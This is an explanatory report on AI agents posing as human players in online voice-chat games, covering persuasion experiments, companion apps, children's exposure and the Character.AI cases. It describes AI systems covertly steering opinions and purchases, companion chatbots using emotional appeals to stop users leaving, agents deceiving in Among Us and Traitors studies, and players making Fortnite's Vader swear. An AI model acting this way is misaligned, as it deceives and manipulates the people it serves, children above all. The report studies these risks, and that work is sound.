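Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest measure of the harm done by falsely accusing a player of being a bot. It included 180 people who played with a human but had been told that their partner was a bot. The label reduced cooperation with these human partners, just as it did with bots. A suspicious squadmate is less certain than someone who has been told, so cooperation may fall less in a single match. But a squadmate can also do things that the experiment did not allow, such as muting the player, refusing to revive them or reporting the account.

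Players who speak through a generated voice would be suspected of being AI more often than others. Li and colleagues' judges called 64% of the dialogues made with text-to-speech software machine, about twice the rate for natural human speech. Those scripted dialogues are an imperfect stand-in for a person who speaks through a generated voice, but they are the nearest available. If three squadmates each had to judge such a voice independently, the chance that at least one would call it AI is about 95%, compared with about 65% for a natural voice. Both figures would be far lower in a real match, because most players would never think about whether a voice was AI, but the gap would probably remain.

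Some players use generated voices because strangers cannot follow their speech. Others use them to hide their age or sex, because they are abused when they don't. A squad that treats every synthetic voice as a bot would shut both groups out of conversations that the technology had only recently let them join.

Players whose natural speech is unusual could also be mistaken for machines. Listeners associated machines with regular rhythm, flat pitch, misplaced stress, formal sentences and a lack of "ums". A player using a second language may build each sentence carefully and put the stress in the wrong place. Flat intonation is common in Parkinson's disease and occurs in some autistic people, and a player who is hard of hearing may reply late. Li and colleagues did not test how judges treat such speakers, so this is an inference from the cues that listeners use. But their figure of 30% for wrongly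 suspected humans is an average, and people who share several of these features would probably be suspected more often.

Players who are repeatedly mistaken for machines also have few ways to prove otherwise. An agent instructed to keep up a human persona would also say "I'm human." Laughing, swearing or recalling last night's match might persuade a friend, but a stranger in a twenty-minute game has little to check these against. Labels could settle the question, but they bring other problems. The easiest response is to switch off the microphone, but then the squad loses whatever the player would have told it, and the player becomes harder to tell from an ordinary silent bot.

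## How could a synthetic player manipulate someone?

An agent pursues whatever aim its operator has set, and its squadmates may have no way to find out what that is. A player who mistakes it for a person will probably assume that it joined the match for the usual reasons, to win and to have some company. Influence becomes manipulation when it depends on hiding the aim behind it, or on bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it.

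### Who would run such an agent

A publisher would want people to play longer and buy more. It decides who joins each match and already has records of what people play and buy. Players recognise a banner in the game's shop as advertising, but if a squadmate they believe is human says that a new outfit looks good, they are likely to hear only one player's taste and miss the sales motive. Unlabelled bots in *PUBG* appear to have increased playing time, but they were silent and sold nothing. Activision's patent application mentions adjusting a language model to players' spending, but only as a possibility.

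A criminal would want money, a login or private images. Passing as human probably matters most here, because a plea for a loan or an offer to swap photos makes little sense from an admitted AI. Agents would appeal to criminals mainly as cheap labour. Winning a stranger's trust can take hours of friendly talk, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that a shortage of people to do such work has limited scams until now. None of the experiments described below measures how often criminals already use talking agents in games or use them to groom minors.

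Another player might use an agent to gain an advantage. Cicero's games against unsuspecting *Diplomacy* players are a documented but imperfect example, because its operators were researchers. A political group could use agents that pass as human to make an opinion look more widely held. If five squadmates mention the same opinion in a week, they look like five people who hold it, even if they are copies of one program and their agreement is no evidence of what players think. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, though their examples do not come from games.

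### How well conversational AI persuades

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Each person's partner was either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something neutral, ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

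AI was also better than canvassers at persuading people to give away real money. In a further experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between AI's effects on opinions and its effects on actions, so an agent that fails to change someone's mind might still get them to act.

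Much of the AI's advantage over people came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. With these limits, it also seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale.

That trade-off matters in a squad because few teammates would listen for the two minutes or so it takes to say 294 words at a normal speaking rate. An agent that talks like a player would therefore probably lose its advantage over human persuaders. It could still be formidable, since the coached debaters it matched moved opinions by almost 10 points in conversation. But those conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes, and participants had agreed to have them. False claims also persuaded people about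 as well as true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Spoken conversation with an AI can also shift people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. Either side could interrupt. Participants rated feminism from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far). When the model held that feminism had not gone far enough, they moved 0.96 points in that direction, compared with people who only recorded their own views. When it took the opposite position, they moved 0.38 points the other way. The researchers had told the model to maintain a position, not to persuade anyone. Even with no assigned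 position, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether the model flattered people or habitually avoided real disagreement. When it did, people felt that the model agreed with them and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than in other conversations. That comparison is weak because about nine in ten conversations contained such behaviour, leaving few to compare them with. The study had no text group, so it does not show whether a voice persuades better than writing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports that spoken AI dialogues changed opinions more than control conversations, but only 24 people took part in the spoken dialogues, and they could read a transcript as they talked.

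The closest evidence on purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot told to promote those books. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%, and only about 15% of people reported noticing any steering.

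However, these readers did not spend their own money. They could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those who had talked to the promoting chatbot were no more likely to keep it. The AI changed which book people chose without making them value it more. A shop that earns more from some brands than others would profit from this kind of steering. A game publisher that sells only its own outfits and weapons would gain less, unless the agent steered players towards more expensive items or got them to buy more often.

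The one long experiment in everyday use, by contrast, found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, it began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

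The main obstacle was a lack of chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is reassuring about agents that slip politics into squad chat, but less reassuring about a publisher's agent, because new weapons, outfits and "one more match" come up in games all the time.

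### Does it help to be taken for human?

Two similar experiments reached different results on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people think it is human. In one, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Some participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers told others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points among those who were told it was human. The researchers had expected the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

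The gap may be somewhat too large because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of those told they had a human partner. The people who remained in that group may have been more trusting than those told they had an AI partner, although they resembled the excluded people in age, education and initial belief.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such difference among 955 people, whose partner was labelled either an AI or an "expert". But an expert is not necessarily human. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner as a person and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

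Both chatbots relied on facts, which can persuade no matter who presents them. Whether a friend's recommendation or a request for help succeeds depends much more on who is speaking, so these experiments may understate what an operator gains by passing an agent off as human.

An AI label may not remove that gain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on 1,500 British adults who chatted with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The shift was 6.3 points when participants could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

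The AI label had little chance of working, because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, already knew that they were talking to an AI. The same label would give new information to a player who had mistaken an agent's voice for a person's. The other result is more useful because it shows that people resist more when they know what a speaker is trying to do. But disclosure is not a dependable defence. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the rate at which people chose sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

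*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* is consistent with the idea that seeming neutral helps a model persuade. People who came to see a model as politically biased rated it about a third of a standard deviation less persuasive. A stranger in a squad appears to have no stake in what another player buys or believes, so an agent posing as one would start with an advantage over an advertisement.

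### How influence could build up in a squad

**Rapport** grows as people win, lose and joke together. An agent that remembers past matches, as PUBG Ally does, could build rapport with many players at once. When a human teammate asks how someone's exam went, the question is some evidence that they care, but software can generate the same question without effort. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can generate warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they are competent.

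Familiarity alone may not make people much easier to persuade. In the basic-income experiment, users' trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks, and its covert arguments then had little effect. However, using a chatbot to plan a trip is different from playing alongside a teammate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

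**Reciprocity** is the feeling of owing something in return for help. When a human runs through gunfire to revive a teammate, the gesture is meaningful because they risk losing the match. The player may feel the same debt to an agent, even though the agent risks nothing that matters to it. None of the experiments here tested this directly, so the strength of the effect in a game is unknown.

**Social proof** is the tendency to go along with what others seem to think. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants discussed their eating habits with an AI agent that tried to change them, sometimes with a second agent listening alongside them. After a friendly introduction, people's attitudes changed more if the second agent was persuaded than if it wasn't. But a persuaded second agent did not produce significantly more change than the persuader alone. One sceptic may therefore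 weaken persuasion at least as much as one convert strengthens it. If one operator controlled all three of a player's squadmates, the player would hear no sceptic in the squad.

**Pressure** works because squads depend on players following calls like "go left" under fire without stopping to think. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and a firefight would do the same. Pressure is more useful to an operator who wants to win the match than to one who wants a password, because players can't stop to type during a firefight.

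**Adaptation** means fitting the approach to the person. The evidence that it helps is mixed. According to the research summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), personal tailoring often makes messages more persuasive, but a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts found that single messages tailored to individuals worked no better than general ones. A publisher's agent could use years of records, while an outsider's would have to learn from what a player says, though people say a good deal over an evening of matches.

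### When someone says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user in 200 chats on each of six such apps, talking briefly and then saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotional appeal to delay the user's departure, with a range from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

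To test whether such appeals work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, kind goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
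| A pretence of physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or the pushier replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user answered politely, despite knowing that Jessie was a chatbot.

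In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, people who read exchanges with clinging or restraining replies were more likely to say that they would give up the app. The hint did not have this effect, which makes it the most tempting of these tactics for a company.

Similar appeals would probably work on someone leaving a game. Players in voice chat usually say when they are leaving, so an agent would know when to speak. A single match would give the player more than five minutes with the agent. Players should also feel more pressure to be polite if they believe a person is asking them to stay. Guilt made no measurable difference in the experiment, but it might in a game, where leaving a squad can let others down.

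A synthetic player would be asking for more time, however. Jessie's most successful reply gained about 80 seconds, but another match might take twenty minutes, and more people would refuse that. The end of a match is also a natural stopping point, and players are used to turning down friends who want one more. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so many may have had nowhere else to be. Similar replies would probably still keep some players in a game longer, but the size of the effect may differ.

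### When the rules reward deceit

In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, while a few secretly act as impostors who eliminate them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* describes 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* played entirely by agents running on the language model Llama 3.2. Another model classed 91.2% of the agents' deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague remarks that mislead without being false, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games where the group expelled more players, but it did not help the impostors win.

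These percentages are rough, because an honest player who saw nothing also speaks vaguely, and a program that reads only the dialogue will often miss what an impostor leaves out. Still, the pattern suggests that looking for lies may not be enough to catch a manipulative agent. An AI squadmate could praise an item accurately and never mention its drawbacks.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) describes a similar game with ten agents, three of whom were told to deceive the rest. When all ten used GPT-4o, 93% of the traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% when all ten used either of two other models. The honest GPT-4o agents cast only 10% of their votes against traitors, although random voting would have put the figure above a third in the first round. Curvo concludes that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detecting it. But each traitor faced only copies of its own model, so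 the GPT-4o traitors may have survived because the honest GPT-4o agents were bad at detecting deception. With ten games per model and no human players, the experiment is weak evidence of how well these agents would deceive people.

Lying is an accepted part of social deduction games such as *Among Us*. Players know that others may lie about their role, and they may lie too. They learn the truth when the game ends, and at worst they lose. In an ordinary shooter, players have not agreed to be deceived about whether a stranger is human. If an AI agent claims to be human, they may never find out that it isn't, and they may act on the belief outside the game by befriending it, confiding in it or spending money.

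The players' agreement, rather than the subject of the lie, separates fair deception from manipulation. The children at the summer camp had joined a game about finding their AI doubles, so an agent that posed as one of them was playing fairly. Players of *Diplomacy* accept that an ally may betray them, so a false promise of support is a legitimate move. Cicero's story about being on the phone with its girlfriend was not legitimate, because it concerned life outside the game, which that agreement doesn't cover.

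*PUBG* players can avoid matches that contain bots, but a general notice that a match includes bots would hardly be enough if an AI teammate turned out to be selling something.

### What a voice adds to what games already do

One objection is that none of this is new. Games already use daily rewards to keep people playing and offers that expire at midnight to get them to buy. Salespeople have long used charm, flattery and a sense of obligation. If players cope with all that, a talking agent may be just another sales technique.

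The e-book experiment allows a partial test because it separated the chatbot from the sales talk. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% of people chose one, which was not clearly more than the 22.4% who did so with the search page. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The conversational format alone therefore added little, while active persuasion had a much larger effect than listing the books first.

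The AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but it did so in writing, where its speed was an advantage. In speech, it might do no better than they did. The canvassers cost £140 an hour, however, so no publisher could afford to put one in every squad.

A voice may not be especially persuasive in itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on political messages in which video had only a small advantage over text. Speech matters in a game for more practical reasons. Players with both hands on the controls can listen when they cannot read. Unlike a limited-time offer, a voice also makes it easier to believe that a person is there.

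Conversations are also harder for outsiders to check than a game's shop or countdown clocks, which parents, journalists and regulators can all see. An agent can speak differently to each squad, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such a system is difficult without access to its objectives and logs, which its operator holds.

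## Why are children and teenagers more exposed?

Children and teenagers often play online with people they have never met, and many already turn to AI for company or advice. An AI posing as a friendly stranger in their squad would therefore fit easily into their habits.

In the United Kingdom, 72% of children aged 8 to 17 play games online, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary by the communications regulator Ofcom. Ofcom's full report, *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), shows that 55% of these players, or about 40% of all children in the age group, at least sometimes play with people they have not met in real life. It also shows that 19% of the players usually play with people they know only online. Computing at School's *Understanding media use among children aged 3–11* cites an earlier Ofcom finding that a third of 8-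 and 9-year-olds who play online do so with people they don't know personally.

Pew Research Center's *Teens and Video Games Today* (2024) found that 85% of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States play video games, and about four in ten play daily. The Digital Wellness Lab, which studies young people's use of technology, reports that boys are more likely than girls to play with strangers and to use games to cope with loneliness.

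Figures on voice chat are harder to find, but a Danish survey of 1,785 children aged 11 to 16 covered their use of Discord, which carries both text and speech. Better Internet for Kids, a European online safety site, reports that 47% of them used Discord in December 2025 (69% of boys and 25% of girls). Of those users, 83% talked with friends on it while gaming, though the share who spoke rather than typed may be lower.

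### How many have an AI companion?

Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship range from about 6% to 72%, mostly because surveys ask different questions. The table converts each result to a share of everyone in the age group.

| What respondents had done | Who | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI companion, broadly defined | US, aged 13–17, spring 2025 | 72 |
| Used one at least a few times a month | US, aged 13–17, spring 2025 | 52 |
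| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | US, aged 9–17, March 2026 | 32 |
| Used a chatbot for casual conversation | US, aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | 16 |
| Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | UK, aged 8–17, published 2026 | 6 |

The first two figures come from a survey of 1,060 teenagers, which CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises. The survey report, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), counted apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI and Replika, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions. A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT to play a film character could be counted as a companion user. Robb, one of the survey's authors, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may also have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number of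 users was still large.

The 16% comes from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which asked specifically about casual conversation. Ofcom's web summary applies its 11% figure for AI friendship to all children, but in the full report the figure covers only those who use AI, who are 56% of the age group. So only a minority still have AI friendships in the ordinary sense, although talking to AI about something personal is common.

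Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, has the best recent data on that habit. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 29% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used it had. A quarter of the children who had these conversations said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. But when asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose the chatbot.

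### What children think they are talking to

Most children of primary-school age know that an AI is not alive, but this does not help them much in recognising what it produces. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a teacher, Ms. Shelby, and an AI called SmartBot. The children watched SmartBot write a story and make a picture, then judged which of the two had produced each of 128 short texts and images, knowing that half came from each.

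The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A comparison group of 49 adults was right only 59% of the time. Yet 95% of the children understood that SmartBot was not alive. Children who used more technology at home did worse, which suggests that familiarity with devices does not protect them, though a correlation among 37 children is weak evidence.

One synthetic voice read all the texts aloud, so the experiment did not test whether children can recognise an artificial voice. The children also could not ask questions. The middle-school pupils who tried to identify their AI doubles at a summer camp did much better than chance, but they were older, could question those they suspected and had a personal interest in exposing them. A child in an ordinary match has usually not been warned that an AI might be playing.

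Children can also know that a machine isn't alive and still believe that it thinks, feels or knows things. Langer and colleagues cite earlier research that found this with robots and Amazon's Alexa, and note that younger children tend to overestimate what such machines can do on their own. According to *The Minds That Matter*, a study of children's trust in robots, children begin at about age seven to separate thinking, emotion and bodily sensation much as adults do. The study found that the mental abilities a robot seemed to have affected how children judged it and whether they trusted it. An agent that says it was scared in the last fight may therefore gain some trust just by seeming to have feelings.

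None of this means that children are generally gullible. Preschoolers consider whether a computer has been right before, and some five- and six-year-olds prefer to get facts from a person rather than the internet, as Langer and colleagues point out. But children may scrutinize voice assistants less. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* compared the assistants with human sources. Children were more likely to trust a teacher's explanation if it explained something than if it was circular, as in "it floats because it stays on top of the water". They may not have applied the same test to the assistant. The researchers suggest that children see assistants more as tools for supplying information, so they might not be as lenient with a talking teammate that seems like another player.

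### Warm words and reminders

Older children respond strongly to how an AI talks, even when they know what it is. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the classmates.

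One chatbot wrote like a devoted friend. It said it cared, called the student brave and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other was supportive but impersonal. It said that AI doesn't experience feelings and referred to what "many students" go through. The children rated both chatbots on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating by the children | Friend-like chatbot | Impersonal chatbot |
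|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The two chatbots differed most in closeness and least in trust. Kim and colleagues treat the difference in trust as real but describe the chatbots as similarly helpful, even though the averages for helpfulness are further apart than those for trust. The children may simply have liked the warmer chatbot better in every way.

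Children chose the friend-like chatbot more often than the impersonal one, while their parents tended to prefer the impersonal one. A parent who approves a game's AI teammate may therefore picture a different companion from the one the child would choose.

Both transcripts labelled the chatbot as AI, so the children knew from the start, and the study does not show what would happen if a child learned midway through a friendship that the friend was a machine. The reminders also came with a stiffer tone, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. An agent that said plainly it was an AI but still joked, remembered and encouraged might lose much less closeness than the impersonal chatbot did. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a machine's openness about what it was lowered trust in it and the tendency to see it as human, even among young children. Telling children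 that an agent is an AI therefore probably changes how they feel about it, but is unlikely to stop them from liking an appealing one.

### How attachment could form in a game

A child can grow fond of a soft toy without believing it is alive. An AI agent can also answer, and a game gives it many chances to do so. The steps below describe what could happen, inferred from findings on chat apps and from what existing game agents can do. None of these studies followed children who played beside such an agent.

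The agent is always available, so a 12-year-old can play with it after school when every friend is at football practice. According to Scientific American, constant availability and apparent empathy are among the features that lead teenagers to turn to chatbots for support. In a team game, the child also needs a squad to play at all, and may call on the agent only for help in the match.

After a couple of weeks of playing together, a child and an agent have a shared history. PUBG Ally already stores such a history for each player. If the child's friends have forgotten an earlier win, the agent may be the only one who can talk about it. The history also makes the agent harder to replace, because a child who moved to another game would have to start again with a stranger.

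An AI teammate can find something to praise in every match. The voice systems in the speech-to-speech Turing test sounded artificial partly because they were so agreeable, but this may not put children off. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot that participants preferred constantly praised the student. A child whose usual teammates mostly complain might find a teammate who praises them a relief.

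Children may then confide in another player during the quiet minutes between matches. In Verizon's *5 things parents should know about kids and online gaming friendships*, a researcher named Rice reports that many children found awkward or emotional subjects easier to raise during a game than face to face. The children were talking about human friends, but confiding in an agent would be easier for the same reasons. Both players are looking at the screen and have something else to do, and either can change the subject by pointing out an enemy.

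Children may also find it hard to stop playing with an agent. In a Common Sense Media survey, 20% of children who use AI said going without it for a month would be somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of those who use it daily. The question covered every kind of AI, so some children may have been thinking of help with homework. The experiments in which companion apps delayed people's goodbyes involved only adults. But many parents already argue with their children about playing "one more match", and an agent that took the child's side would make it harder for parents to end the game.

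Some children are more likely than others to form such an attachment. In Kim and colleagues' study, children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Neither result shows that AI causes loneliness, since lonely children may well turn to AI for company. In either case, the children most attached to an agent may have the fewest people around to notice the attachment.

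### A known AI and a supposed child

A child may become attached to an agent that openly says it is AI or to one that passes as another child. The attachment may feel the same, but in the second case the child is deceived about what the agent is.

A child who plays with a labelled agent knows that it is an AI, and knows or can learn that a company runs it. The agent may still keep children up late, flatter them or give them bad advice, and young children may believe it feels more than it does. But a parent can talk to the child about it as a product and set limits on it, as with any other part of the game.

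Suppose a child believes that an AI teammate is Max, a 12-year-old who lives a few towns away. Children often trade secrets, and each takes a risk by telling one. The agent can invent a secret, at no risk to itself, and get a real one in return. A request for a photo or a real name may also seem harmless, because the child has learned to be wary of unknown adults rather than of other children. The child may worry about hurting Max's feelings by leaving, defend Max to suspicious parents and look forward to meeting, all of which would be reasonable if Max were real.

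Discovering that Max was software would also affect a child differently from losing a valued companion that was labelled as AI. The child would have to reconsider months of conversations, and might wonder which of their other voice-chat friends are real people.

Kim and colleagues tested only chatbots that children knew were AI, and the surveys mostly ask about those too. This research therefore doesn't measure how much more a child would confide in an AI they believed was another child. Experiments with adults have had mixed results on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people believe it is human, and they involved factual arguments rather than friendship.

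A younger sibling or friend who only overhears the agent may also miss the label. The agent may not detect that it is talking to a child. Commercial voice systems were poor at judging age from sound in Bartelds and colleagues' tests, so an agent that should be more careful with children needs to get their age from another source, such as the account.

### The Character.AI cases

The best-known allegations that companion agents harmed young people concern Character.AI, an app where users create and talk to AI characters. Because it is a chat app, its history illustrates the risks of long private conversations rather than those of a squad's voice chat.

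In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the app had caused it. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the boy died by suicide after a breakdown that had much to do with his romantic and sexual involvement with one of the app's characters. Other families brought similar suits. According to a court filing by US states, these suits alleged that the chatbots had manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content and violence.

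According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, the company being sued argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case and that the app was not legally a product. In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the characters' output as protected speech, and she held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks.

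The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and Garcia formally ended the case on 15 October 2026 without a verdict. Three other family suits ended in settlements the same month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not in the court record. As of 25 October 2026, Moen reports, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. No court has upheld or rejected the central allegations against Character.AI.

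Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This protected young users from further conversations of the kind the families described, but the company's decision also ended friendships that some of them may have cared about a great deal. A publisher that withdrew a popular AI teammate would face the same problem.

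The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company later announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for the app was worth more than $32 million and that the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards.

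The sale of Character.AI covers users' accounts and conversations as well as the software. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that it includes the chat histories of about 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected, arguing that the buyer should keep Character.AI's original privacy commitments. A judge must still approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

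When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The opinion article *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from the states' court filing in the dispute. A human friend can betray a secret too, but a company could sell two million children's secrets in one transaction. An AI teammate that remembers personal details would build up a similar record unless its publisher kept the memory on the player's own device or deleted it.

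Teenagers describe milder problems much more often than the kind of harm alleged in court. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 34% of teenage users in the 2025 companion survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Parents would probably hear even less about a remark in voice chat, which usually leaves nothing on the screen for them to find.

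### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, a shooter popular with children and teenagers. Players who recruited the *Star Wars* villain could talk to him aloud during the match, and he answered in an imitation of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice, which Jones's family had approved. Google's Gemini generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech.

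Players soon got Vader to swear, and recordings spread online. Epic quickly released a fix. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also filed a complaint, saying Epic had replaced performers' work without negotiating with the union.

Vader was a non-player character rather than a synthetic player, and even a young child could tell that he came from a film, so the episode isn't evidence of how well an agent could pass as human. It shows that a large publisher was willing to release a talking agent to a young audience, and that its safeguards soon failed in public. A famous villain attracts people who try to make him misbehave and post the results, which helped Epic find the fault quickly. If an agent said something equally unsuitable to one child in a private squad, there might be no recording or complaint.

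### Adults behind a child's voice

An adult can pass as a child in written chat just by typing like one, but in voice chat the adult's own voice has been an obstacle. Voice changers that alter pitch as someone speaks have been available for years, and many players use them as a joke. AI voice conversion can go further by turning one person's speech into another voice while keeping the words and much of the timing and emotion.

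An adult who speaks this way is harder to expose than an AI agent because the adult is human. The adult laughs when the others laugh, remembers last night's match and can truthfully deny being a bot. Any test that relies on an AI's slow replies or odd conversation would correctly pass the adult as human. The child needs to know the speaker's age, and a system that only separated people from machines could make matters worse by confirming that the supposed 12-year-old was a real person.

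A fully automated agent could hold many friendly conversations at once, and an offender could take over once a child had begun to trust it. This is technically plausible because the parts needed to build a talking agent are on sale, but that does not show that offenders are doing it.

It is unclear from the available figures how common either practice is. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 293,000 reports of online enticement in the first half of 2024 and 518,720 in the first half of 2025, according to the US campaign group Enough Is Enough. Online enticement means communicating with a child online for sexual purposes. Some of the 77% rise may be due to fuller reporting, because a US law passed in 2024 required online companies to report enticement. The figures do not show how many cases began in games or involved a disguised voice.

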